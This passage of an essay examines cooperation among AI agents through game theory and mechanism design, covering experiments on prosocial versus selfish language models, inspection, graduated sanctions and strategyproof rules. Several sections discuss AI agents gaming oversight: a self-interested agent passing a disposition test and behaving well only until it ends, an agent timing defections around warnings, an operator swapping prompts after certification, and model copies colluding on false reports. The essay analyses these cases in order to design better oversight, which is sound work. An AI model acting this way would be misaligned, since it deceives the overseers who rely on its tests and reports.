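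More generally, they prove that a high enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents have the information they need to identify it. The agents have this information in the hidden-effort game. But if neither firm's agent knows whether this week's code needs careful testing, both can release it too early even with the best intentions.

Even when the best outcome is an equilibrium, agents can also end up in a worse one. In a stag hunt, two agents do best if both join a risky project, but each prefers to stay out if the other does. Suppose each gets 5 points if both join and 2 if both stay out. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that expects the other to stay out would lower its own payoff from 2 to 0 and the total from 4 to 3 by joining. If both expect this, both stay out, even if each cares about the other's payoff as much as its own.

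Huang and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma excludes this version of the game, because it requires every cooperative act to raise the total payoff whatever the other players do. The stag hunts in their experiments meet that requirement, so their prosocial agents never faced a coordination problem in which goodwill alone is insufficient.

Prosocial dispositions can even make outcomes worse outside social dilemmas. Huang and colleagues cite work by Caragiannis and others in which a similar form of altruism made results provably worse in congestion games, where players choose between shared routes or resources. Huang and colleagues reply that these games are not social dilemmas, since no action is always the cooperative one and the best choice depends on what everyone else does. That is correct, but the engineer's agents might well face such a game if they had to choose between several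 queues.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, rather than as a trait of individual agents. In its imagined example, rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system meets its own objective. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an agent can conform perfectly to its specification, including the values in it, and still take part in a harmful collective pattern. They want designers to treat institutions as a basic part of the system. Their argument is compatible with wanting prosocial agents, but it suggests that making each agent prosocial individually isn't enough.

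### The experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The games were prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts presented as stories. In one story, the head of trust and safety at a company that rents out AI models must recommend either enforcing safeguards against fraud or relaxing them to grow faster, while a rival company faces the same choice. Each game had an ordinary version with two actions, cooperate or defect, and a hidden-effort version with four, in which players also chose high or low effort.

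Some agents received a selfish prompt and others a prosocial one, while base agents received neither. The agents also played under three contract conditions. In the first, they chose their actions without communicating. In the second, they negotiated an agreement in ordinary language for up to five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the third, another model turned their agreement into a program that could impose fines, transfer points or override a player's action. When effort was hidden, the program could detect whether a player cooperated but not how hard it worked.

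The table shows the percentage of hidden-effort games in which the players reached exactly the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

| Contract | Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial | Stag hunt, selfish | Stag hunt, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 99.5 | 15.1 | 100.0 |
| Unenforced | 10.4 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 99.5 |
| Enforced | 38.9 | 99.9 | 32.1 | 97.7 |

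Huang and colleagues report that the gap under enforced contracts was 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt, roughly the difference between the selfish agents' scores and a perfect 100. In the ordinary versions, where the contract could cover everything, the gap was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36). This fits the theory well, although a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the gap had disappeared.

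The contracts worked for the conduct they could govern. With enforcement, selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 per cent in the stag hunt. But they held back effort, which is why so few games ended in the best outcome.

The score exaggerates the loss because it counts a near miss as a complete failure. A pair with one hard worker and one slacker scores zero, although in the running example it earns 97 per cent of the best total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63 per cent of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the stag hunt they earned 87 per cent, even though the gap in scores was wider there.

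Even some of the payoff loss is avoidable. In the story about safeguards, two hard workers get 46 points each, for a total of 92. By the paper's formula, one hard worker and one slacker would get 25 and 60, for a total of 85, so a contract that reached this equilibrium would lose only 8 per cent. But two identical agents that choose at the same moment have no obvious way to decide which of them should slack, and the rules of the negotiation didn't allow them to mention effort in the contract. They therefore couldn't name one agent as the hard worker and compensate it, although that agreement would need no check on effort. The experiment shows that current models leave a large loss under the contracts they write for themselves, while the theorem concerns the loss that remains under the best possible contract.

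The prosocial prompt also limits what we can conclude from the high scores. In the fishing game described below, the prompt told each agent to maximise the group's catch, and that its reward would be 50 if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40. An agent that accepts this has no private interest to set aside and only has to work out the best joint plan, so the prompt nearly removes the dilemma. The results therefore don't show how agents with moderate goodwill would behave. They also don't test inherited prosociality, especially since four of the five models, given no prompt of either kind, played the ordinary games as if λ were about zero.

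### The shared lake

The other experiment consisted of 900 runs of a fishing game, each lasting up to 12 months. Five agents shared a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish. In the predictable version, the fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to the lake's limit. If each agent took 10 tons a month, 50 tons would remain and grow back to 100, so the group could catch 600 tons in a year. In the unpredictable version, the stock multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5. Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five and used similar contract conditions, except that agents without a formal contract could still talk.

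On average across the contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive for about four months longer. The agents also overfished less and shared the catch slightly more equally. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 tons. Compared with no contract, enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 tons in the predictable lake and made no clear difference in the unpredictable one.

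The enforced contracts failed largely because the agents drafted them badly. They often set quotas far below what the lake could sustain. One group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. A group of Grok agents agreed on 6 tons each for the coming month, but the program would impose that figure every month until the group replaced it. When a contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. They kept bad contracts far too often, which is the opposite of economists' worry that parties couldn't commit to leaving a contract alone.

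This makes the lake weaker evidence for the theorem. In the predictable version, a competent engineer could have written a complete contract in one line: 10 tons each. Agents may miss such contracts less often as models improve, but better drafting won't reveal hidden effort. Prosocial agents still kept an advantage of about 109 tons in the unpredictable version, where a good contract is harder to write.

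Prosocial agents didn't always write good contracts either. When prosocial GPT-4o agents fished the unpredictable lake under enforced contracts, the fish survived in all five runs. But in three of them, the catch shrank to around one ton per agent, the smallest the game allowed.

### Protecting prosocial agents from exploitation

Groups in which every agent was prosocial had the best results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse, and that the defector gains more than the other agents as long as it is the only one exploiting the group.

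Operators therefore face their own dilemma when they choose an agent. In the running game, two operators get 3 points each if both deploy prosocial agents with λ above 2, and 1 each if both deploy selfish ones. An operator that deploys the only selfish agent gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested operator does best by deploying a selfish agent whatever the other does. Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma every agent earns more under full cooperation than in any equilibrium between self-interested agents. This result gives a developer or regulator a good reason to want prosocial agents everywhere, but it gives a single operator no reason to be the first to deploy one.

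They propose certification as a remedy. Agents could inspect each other's code, or check for a prosocial instruction in the prompt, before agreeing to work together. Certification would also require reliable tests of an agent's disposition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* calls for research into which agent properties lead to good outcomes in groups and how to measure them. Prompts are easier to inspect than dispositions, but an operator could show one prompt and run another, so someone would have to verify that the agent being inspected is the one that will act.

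Prosocial agents can also protect themselves by choosing their partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a marketplace simulation that takes up Huang and colleagues' theorem, borrows one of its safeguards from RepuNet. Fu and colleagues designed RepuNet to combine reputations with the freedom to cut ties with defectors. Cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 in games where agents contribute to a common fund. On the engineer's cluster, all four agents must share a queue, so a considerate agent cannot avoid an inconsiderate one unless the engineer gives it somewhere else to run its jobs.

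## The case for rules that suit a mix of self-interested and prosocial agents

The engineer usually can't tell whether an agent in her queue is considerate or selfish, and she may well have some of each. On the mixed view, she should therefore choose rules that work reasonably well for both types.

The economist Julian Le Grand developed this position for the British welfare state. In *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, Le Grand (1997) argued that its designers had expected public-spirited people ("knights") to fund and run it, and patients, pupils and tenants to accept whatever it gave them ("pawns"). By the 1990s, policymakers had come to regard all these people as self-interested ("knaves"). Le Grand found that neither group had much evidence for its view, and he thought policy should start from the assumption that we don't know what motivates people.

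### Incentives that appeal to both types

Designing rules for self-interested agents, as the worst-case argument recommends when motives are unknown, may discourage prosocial ones. Le Grand considers a hospital where most doctors do their best on a fixed salary but a few consultants spend their time on the golf course. Performance-related pay would give those consultants a reason to work. The devoted doctors might carry on as before, but they might also start to wonder whether they had been working too hard for too little.

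One reply is that this doesn't matter, because a doctor who turns into a knave will respond to the same bonus as the golfers. Le Grand answers that there is something distasteful about a system that makes public-spirited people selfish. He adds that the reply works only if doctors can't game the bonus scheme. If they can make their figures look better than their work, the hospital still needs doctors who won't.

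He therefore looks for "robust" policies, which succeed whichever motive people have. One of his examples is a grant that paid up to two-thirds of the cost of improving surgeries that family doctors owned. A knight would apply to give patients a better surgery, and a knave to raise the value of the property. Through this scheme and a similar one, spending came to £6,500 a year per doctor, compared with £620 for doctors' suites in health centres. Le Grand counts this as a success. The figures show that the incentive was strong, but they don't quite show that it suited both types, because they would look much the same if every doctor were a knave responding to a generous subsidy.

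Another of his examples is easier to apply to the cluster. Some family doctors held a budget for their patients' care and could keep any surplus, provided they spent it to benefit patients. The engineer could similarly give each firm a weekly quota of machine time, let it carry over half of any unused hours, and return the other half to the common pool. This rule works even though she can't identify wasteful jobs. A self-interested agent will save an hour of machine time whenever the half hour it keeps is worth more to it than the effort of saving. A prosocial agent also values the half hour that goes to the pool, so it will save more.

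The rule is vulnerable if the engineer sets the quotas by asking each agent how much time it needs, because a self-interested agent will exaggerate and collect the surplus. Robust incentives can also be unfair. Le Grand proposes that the state provide a basic level of long-term care and match any private contribution above it, pound for pound, up to a limit. He concedes that this gives more to those who can contribute more.

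### When inspection is worth its cost

If no such incentive is available, the engineer can inspect the agents. Suppose 100 agents use the cluster, each knave reduces the group's score by 10 points, and inspecting everyone reduces it by 100 points but deters every knave. Inspection is then worthwhile when there are more than 10 knaves.

Now suppose that inspection also offends the knights, as it sometimes does with people, and each knight withdraws voluntary effort worth 2 points. There are 100 − *k* knights, so inspection costs

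100 + 2(100 − *k*) = 300 − 2*k*

Inspection now pays only when 10*k* is greater than 300 − 2*k*, which means more than 25 knaves.

| Knaves among 100 agents | Loss without inspection | Loss with inspection, knights unaffected | Loss with inspection, knights withdraw effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 290 |
| 15 | 150 | 100 | 270 |
| 25 | 250 | 100 | 250 |
| 40 | 400 | 100 | 220 |

With 15 knaves, an engineer who overlooks the side effect will expect inspection to save the group 50 points, but the group will actually lose another 120. So she needs to know roughly how many knaves there are and how knights react to suspicion, neither of which is easy to find out.

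She can avoid much of the problem by inspecting fewer agents. If complaints from other users narrow the search to 20 agents, including all 15 knaves, she loses 20 points by inspecting them and 10 by offending the five knights, for a total of 30. This is far better than inspecting everyone or no one, and she needs only some clue from the agents' conduct about where to look.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

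Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose that regulators respond to how businesses behave, an approach they call responsive regulation. They argue that firms that care about profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of firms that want to behave responsibly. The same executive may care about profit at one moment and about behaving responsibly at another. They arrange the regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and harsher measures such as fines and the loss of a licence nearer the top.

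In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a presumption that regulators should use gentler and cheaper measures until these fail. He thinks firms cooperate with the gentle measures partly because they can see that the regulator is able to move to harsher ones. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), writing about tax administration in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that the regulator should return to gentler measures once cooperation resumes, explain its disapproval and listen to objections. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which firms are self-interested, because it can start with persuasion and penalise the firms that ignore it.

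The threat of the harshest penalty has to be credible. John Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, acknowledges that the approach needs a "big stick" and that big sticks are expensive, which is a problem for poorer states. A platform has an advantage because it can revoke an agent's access instantly at almost no cost. But the engineer may hesitate to suspend her largest customer's agents. Braithwaite expects money to corrupt a regulator that deals only with business, so he wants third parties such as consumer groups to take part. On the cluster, the other three firms could play that role if they could see how she treats each firm.

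The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern in communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels for generations. They tended to use graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. A small penalty reminds the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheating is noticed. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an emergency could cause lasting resentment.

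Graduated sanctions also help when the monitor makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the platform detects 25% of defections and wrongly flags 5% of cooperators. If it fines agents at the first flag, a constant defector is five times as likely to be fined in any round as a cooperator. Suppose instead that the first flag brings only a warning, which lapses after a clean round, and two flags in a row bring a fine. The chance of being flagged in any two consecutive rounds is 1 in 16 for a constant defector and 1 in 400 for a cooperator, so the defector's risk is now 25 times the cooperator's.

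A calculating knave, however, will defect only until it receives a warning, cooperate until the warning lapses, and then start again. The chance that it is flagged for defecting and then mistakenly flagged in the next round is only 1 in 80. Longer-lasting warnings would make this strategy less profitable, but they would also leave honest agents one mistake away from a fine for longer. Gentle first steps therefore best suit agents that mean well or make mistakes, and they slightly benefit agents that know exactly how many offences they can commit without being fined.

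The engineer can attach warnings to the operator to stop agents from getting a new first warning under each new name. She also has to make the warnings clear, since an agent that can't work out what it did wrong can't correct it even if it wants to. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* treats the interpretability and legitimacy of a sanction as subjects to study separately from the sanction itself.

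### Guarantees for a mixed population

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design networks whose computers belong to different people. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a service in which members store backups of one another's files. BAR stands for the three kinds of node, or computer, in their model:

- A Byzantine node may do anything at all. It may be broken, hacked or malicious, or it may pursue a goal the designer doesn't know about.
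- An altruistic node follows the protocol exactly, even when it would gain by departing from it.
- A rational node departs from the protocol only if it gains by doing so.

Rational nodes correspond to knaves, or self-interested agents. Altruistic nodes correspond only roughly to knights, or prosocial agents, because they obey the rules rather than care about others, and a prosocial agent might break a rule to help a neighbour. An AI agent that doesn't care about fines would count as a Byzantine node.

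The service works if at most (*n* − 2)/3 of its *n* nodes are Byzantine and all the others are rational. One intended user group, a set of 50 charities, could therefore tolerate up to 16 Byzantine members. Altruists may be present, but the guarantees don't depend on them, so the service is designed for self-interested agents and also tolerates a limited number of saboteurs and breakdowns.

Much of the backup service's design relies on accountability. If a node signs a promise to store a file and later signs and returns the wrong data, the two signed messages prove its misconduct to everyone. Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider can't tell whether a node failed to reply or its accuser is lying. Other nodes therefore refuse to serve a node that doesn't send an expected message, and they give extra work, known as "penance", to one that replies late. Where the protocol offers a choice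 between two messages, the designers balance the resources each one uses so that a node gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. In tests, the service backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority controls entry and gives each member a single identity. They also assume that rational nodes don't collude, counting any that do as Byzantine, and that a rational node follows the protocol when it would do equally well by deviating. These assumptions are plausible for students in one dormitory, another of the intended groups, but not for a marketplace open to anonymous agents.

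Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, brought the same idea into mechanism design. In his model, up to *k* of the *n* players are "faulty" and don't act on their known preferences. They may be confused or malicious, and nobody knows who they are. He looks for rules under which each non-faulty player does best by following its recommended action, whatever the faulty players do, as long as the other non-faulty players follow theirs. If *k* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *k* is *n* − 1, each player's action must be best whatever everyone else does, as in a strategyproof rule.

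A strategyproof rule may not be enough when some agents are faulty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an agent does best by bidding honestly. Suppose three agents value a slot on the cluster at 10, 8 and 5 points. If the third is faulty and bids 12, it wins a slot it values at only 5, and efficiency falls to 50 per cent even though the other two bid honestly. Eliaz therefore requires a rule to produce the intended outcome despite the faulty players' actions. A generous agent can also count as faulty. If the first agent bids 7 out of kindness to the second, the slot goes to the second, which values it less.

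Eliaz proves that suitable rules exist if there are at least three players, *k* is below *n*/2 − 1, and the designer's goal meets two technical conditions. With seven players, for example, the rules work even if two are faulty. Each player reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a number. If at least five agree, their proposal stands, so two faulty players can't overturn it. If only four agree, the other three can replace the outcome, but only with one that none of them would prefer if the majority's report were true. At least one of those three isn't faulty, and that player has no reason to join the challenge unless the majority's report is false. In the remaining cases, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome.

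Eliaz's proof requires the players to know one another's preferences, and agents from competing firms generally won't. He also admits that his rules can leave undesirable Nash equilibria in place. He argues that players are unlikely to settle on them, because each player would have to predict what the others believe about the faulty players.

### What a little honesty adds

The designer's task is harder with faulty players and much easier with slightly honest ones. *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) defines a partially honest agent as one that prefers to tell the truth when doing so doesn't worsen its outcome, but will still lie for any gain.

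In the standard theory, a designer who relies on Nash equilibrium can achieve only goals that satisfy a condition called monotonicity. This condition requires that if the designer wants outcome *a* under one set of preferences but not under another, some agent must have changed from liking *a* at least as much as some alternative to preferring that alternative. This excludes many goals. If agents may have any preferences at all, a rule that always picks a single outcome satisfies monotonicity only if it picks the same outcome every time.

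Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more agents, monotonicity is unnecessary if one agent is partially honest, even if the designer doesn't know which one. The only remaining condition on the goal is that an outcome must count as acceptable if all the agents, or all but one, rank it first.

Suppose three agents must report their preferences so that the engineer can choose a day for maintenance. Their true preferences make Tuesday the right choice, but all three submit the same false report, which points to Monday. Under Dutta and Sen's rules, any two matching reports determine the day, so no agent can change it alone. Self-interested agents therefore have no reason to correct the lie, and it can persist. A partially honest agent will correct its report because telling the truth leaves it no worse off, so the shared lie is no longer an equilibrium, though a shared truthful report still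 is.

The result requires very little of the agents, but it has narrow uses. Every agent must already know every other agent's preferences. When too few reports match, the agent that names the highest number chooses the outcome, and it is hard to imagine a real platform settling disputes that way. With only two agents, some goals cannot be achieved even if both are partially honest, and many deals between AI agents will have two parties. This kind of honesty also doesn't help with hidden effort. In the software project, an agent gains a third of a point by slacking, which is more than enough to tempt it.

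*Direct Implementation* connects the two lines of work. It justifies simple rules, under which agents just report their preferences, on the grounds either that some opponents may behave irrationally or that agents may dislike telling white lies.

### When the whole mix changes at once

People's characters vary more or less independently, so the proportion of self-interested people in a large group is usually close to the average. If each of 100 people has a 20% chance of being self-interested, usually between 12 and 28 of them will be. But 100 agents that are copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to share a disposition. If they do, a 20% chance that the model is self-interested means a 20% chance that all 100 agents are and an 80% chance that none are.

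Each group has an average of 20 knaves, and in the inspection example each loses an average of 200 points without inspection and 260 with it, including the knights' lost effort. If the engineer has to decide in advance and cares only about the expected total, she shouldn't inspect either group. But if she doesn't inspect the copies, there is a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000 points.

Her decision changes if harm grows faster than the number of knaves, as it may in a crowded queue. Suppose the group loses *k*²/2 points to *k* knaves, so that it still loses 200 to 20 of them. The expected loss without inspection is now 208 points for the independent agents and 1,000 for the copies. With inspection it is still 260, so she should now inspect only the copies. An average taken from experience isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show how the knaves are distributed.

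One advantage of copies is that the engineer can learn a lot about the others by inspecting one. Suppose each inspection adds 1 point to her loss and shows the agent's type. If the agent is a knight, she loses 3 points, including its lost effort, and can leave the other 99 alone. If it is a knave, she inspects all 100 and loses 100 points. Her expected loss falls to 22.4 points, about a tenth of what it would be without inspection. She has to repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model, since an update could turn all 100 knights into knaves at once.

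Shared dispositions also undermine the formal guarantees. With 100 nodes, the backup service can tolerate 32 Byzantine ones, and Eliaz's rules can tolerate 48 faulty players. Those margins are generous if faults occur independently, but if 50 of the agents run the same model and it develops a fault, both limits are exceeded. *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that some kinds of large game can withstand some irrational behaviour and collusion, but a popular model's share of the population can easily exceed the amount they tolerate. Dutta and Sen's condition is also safer in a varied population. It requires one partially honest agent, which seems a modest assumption when the agents run many different models, but if they are all copies of one model, either all are partially honest or none is.

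Real populations will lie somewhere in between, because operators use several models and give them different instructions. Those instructions can greatly change how agents behave. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) had eight language models vote on a law that would permanently remove one member from a group that shared a fishery. Under the same law, agents approved their own removal between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on a short note in the prompt. Two copies of one model with different prompts may therefore behave less alike than two different models with the same prompt. A prompt template that many operators copy could also shift the behaviour of several models together.

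### Proving that an agent will cooperate

If agents could check one another's dispositions, prosocial agents could cooperate among themselves and guard against everyone else. Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code before they act. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This works for exact copies, but a single extra space in one program's code would end the cooperation.

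*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One kind defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates with a defector. Another kind cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

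With a large enough limit on proof length, two suspicious programs cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect, the opposite of what one might expect. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says roughly that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that two suspicious programs cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so such a proof exists and they do. The same reasoning produces a proof that two trusting programs defect, so they defect.

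The length limit matters in simpler cases too. A trusting program that considers only proofs of up to ten characters can't prove that a program written to always defect will defect, so it cooperates and loses.

Language models are poor candidates for this method. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers as well as the prompt, and nobody knows how to write a useful proof about how such a system will treat a partner. The method also proves only how an agent will act, not its motive. That is enough for a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, since a self-interested agent that provably cooperates is as good a partner as a prosocial one. But where nobody can define or observe the right conduct, as with careful work on shared software, there is no definite claim to prove.

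### How a knave could pass as a knight

A platform that can't verify agents' dispositions might still screen for them by offering a choice that knights and knaves make differently. Suppose the engineer asks each newcomer to give up machine time worth 12 points to its firm and 18 to the firms waiting in the queue. Any agent above the two-thirds threshold for mutual cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma values those 18 points at more than 12, so it gives up the time. A knave does so only if being trusted is worth more than 12 points to it.

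The most dangerous knaves are therefore the most likely to pass. A knave that expects to gain 20 points by exploiting the engineer's trust will sacrifice the 12 points and end up 8 ahead, while one that could gain only 5 will not. A larger sacrifice would deter more knaves, but the operators of honest agents would have to bear it too, and some would prefer an agent that didn't give away their machine time.

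A test that requires no sacrifice is even easier to pass, because a self-interested agent that recognises it can behave well until it ends. Even an agent that isn't pretending may look better than it is if the test is too easy. Rehm compared five versions of the prompt, some of which urged duty to the community or self-interest. When fish were plentiful, the agents' approval of their own removal differed by no more than 9 percentage points across the versions. When the fishery couldn't support everyone, it differed by nearly 90 points, so a test run only when fish were plentiful could miss almost all of that difference.

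As with certification, the operator can also cheat by changing the prompt after the test. Random checks during normal work are harder to evade than an entrance test, especially when the cluster is busy and agents lose out by holding back. The engineer can also limit how much an agent can gain between checks. If no agent can take more than 12 points' worth of extra machine time before its next check, a knave that gave up 12 points to get in can at best break even.

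## How much efficiency is lost when rules must withstand strategic behaviour

An engineer who uses a strategyproof rule doesn't need to know which agents are knaves, because even a knave has no reason to lie. But strategyproof rules can't always reach the best outcome. Huang and colleagues' cooperation gap came from conduct that a contract couldn't cover because it was hidden. A group can also lose efficiency when every action is visible, because only the agents know what they want.

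Strategyproofness requires reporting honestly to be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be best on average, for an agent that has correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be honest. Strategyproofness still protects the group when agents misjudge one another, but it can lose more efficiency.

### Choosing without payments

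Suppose seven agents vote on a day for maintenance. The day with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier day. Three agents vote for Monday and three for Tuesday. The seventh prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. An honest vote for Wednesday would let Monday win the tie, so the seventh agent does better by falsely voting for Tuesday, which then wins.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes, doesn't use chance and lets agents rank the outcomes in any order, it is strategyproof (no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences) only if one fixed agent always gets its favourite. Such a dictatorship can be very inefficient. If seven agents were choosing a day, it would choose Monday because one agent slightly preferred it, even if Monday was much worse for the other six.

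The theorem doesn't apply if there are only two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof, or if the agents' preferences have a suitable structure. Suppose five agents want maintenance to start at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 o'clock, and each prefers times closer to its ideal. The engineer can choose the middle report, 3 o'clock. The agent that wants 10 o'clock can't move the result towards 10 by exaggerating, because its report is already above the middle one. The middle report also minimises the total distance from the agents' ideal times, so if harm is proportional to distance, using this strategyproof rule loses no efficiency here.

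### Charging agents for their influence

Payments make better rules possible. Under the pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, the group chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays a tax equal to the loss its report imposes on the others:

tax on agent *i* = *H* − *O*

Here *H* is the highest total the other agents could get if *i* were absent, and *O* is their total under the outcome the group chooses.

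Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must decide whether to upgrade the cluster's software. The upgrade is worth 40 points to A, 30 to B and −50 to C, because C would have to rewrite its jobs. The total is 20, so the upgrade goes ahead.

| Agent | Value of the upgrade | *H* | *O* | Tax | Value after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | −50 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −50 |

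None of them can gain by lying. A pays a tax of 20 points for an upgrade worth 40 to it, and reporting a higher value would change neither the decision nor the tax. C could block the upgrade by reporting −71, but it would then pay 70 points to avoid a loss of 50.

However, the taxes total 30 points, which is more than the upgrade's surplus of 20. If the money leaves the group, the three agents end up 10 points worse off in total than if they had never considered the upgrade.

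Returning the money in equal shares would give agents a reason to lie. If A reports 21 instead of 40, the upgrade still goes ahead and A still pays 20, but B's tax rises from 10 to 29. A's refund therefore rises from 10 points to just over 16. B can gain in the same way by reporting 11. If both do this, their reports total 32, which is less than C's 50, and the group rejects a worthwhile upgrade.

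Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that when agents can have any valuations, no strategyproof rule, even one that refunds payments, can always choose the best outcome and keep all the money within the group.

The firms lose the money they pay in taxes, but it isn't wasted if the engineer collects it and spends it on new machines. In some cases, part of the money can also be refunded. In the earlier second-price auction, three agents value a slot at 10, 8 and 5 points, so the winner pays 8 if all three bid honestly. Under a scheme that Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo developed separately, each agent receives a third of the second-highest bid among the *other* agents, so it can't influence its own refund. The refunds total 6 points, and only 2 leave the group.

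Collusion is a more serious weakness for AI agents. If A and B both report 60, the upgrade would still go ahead if either report were removed, so neither agent pays any tax. They could do the same if the upgrade were worth only 10 points to each, and the group would then lose 30 points. Two copies of one model might settle on the same false report without communicating.

### One buyer and one seller

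Suppose one agent has an hour of machine time and another wants to buy it. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 point, and each agent knows only its own number. Trade is worthwhile whenever the value exceeds the cost.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no rule can make every worthwhile trade happen in such a case, even under the weaker Bayesian standard, if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider adds money. The pivotal approach would keep both agents honest, but it would need a large subsidy, because the platform would charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. With a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, the buyer would pay 0.3, the seller would receive 0.8, and the platform would have to provide the other 0.5, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

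If trade happens only when the value exceeds the cost by at least *t*, the expected gain is

*G*(*t*) = 1/6 − *t*²/2 + *t*³/3

Making every worthwhile trade (*t* = 0) would yield 1/6. The best incentive-compatible rule without a subsidy sets *t* at 1/4 and yields 9/64.

Agents can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

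That outcome requires each agent to predict correctly how far the other will shade its offer. A strategyproof rule can't depend on such predictions. The best such rule is a fixed price of 1/2 that either side may refuse. Trade then happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade.

| Rule | Expected gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best incentive-compatible rule | 9/64 | 84% |
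| Best strategyproof rule | 1/8 | 75% |

The loss is usually much smaller when there are more traders. Preston McAfee (1992) designed a strategyproof rule for markets with many buyers and sellers. At worst, it loses the least valuable worthwhile trade.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) had language models trade in a market with four buyers and four sellers. The best set of three trades was worth 120 points, and the least valuable of the three was worth 5, so McAfee's rule would lose at most 4 per cent. The paper didn't test that rule, but the models lost far more under the five common trading rules it tested. They achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains when a central program matched sealed bids and asks, but only 56.4 per cent when they bargained in random pairs. Some of that loss came from the random pairing, which would have lost about 16 per cent on average even if every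 pair with something to gain had traded.

Greed didn't always cause the losses either. When sellers posted prices and each buyer picked one, buyers received 84 per cent of the gains, but the agents completed only about half of the three worthwhile trades. Although the experiment is small and uses a single set of values, it suggests that a badly chosen trading rule can reduce language models' gains from trade much more than requiring strategyproofness would.

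### Payments that nobody receives

In many computer systems, agents can't pay money but can wait or do pointless computation instead. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden (2008) studied these substitutes for payment in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*. The substitutes are wasteful because nobody gains what the agent gives up.

Suppose the winner of the auction with values of 10, 8 and 5 must wait instead of paying money. It gets 10 points of value but loses 8 by waiting, so the group gains only 2. A lottery would give the group about 7.7 points on average, and it also gives agents no reason to lie. But if the values were 100, 3 and 2, the auction would give the group 97 points and the lottery only 35 on average. Making agents wait for priority is therefore worthwhile mainly when a few jobs matter far more than the rest.

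Hartline and Roughgarden proved that for a single slot, the best rule of this kind always preserves a share of the possible value that shrinks no faster than one over the logarithm of the number of agents. In the worst cases, no such rule can do better.

### The cost in New York's school match

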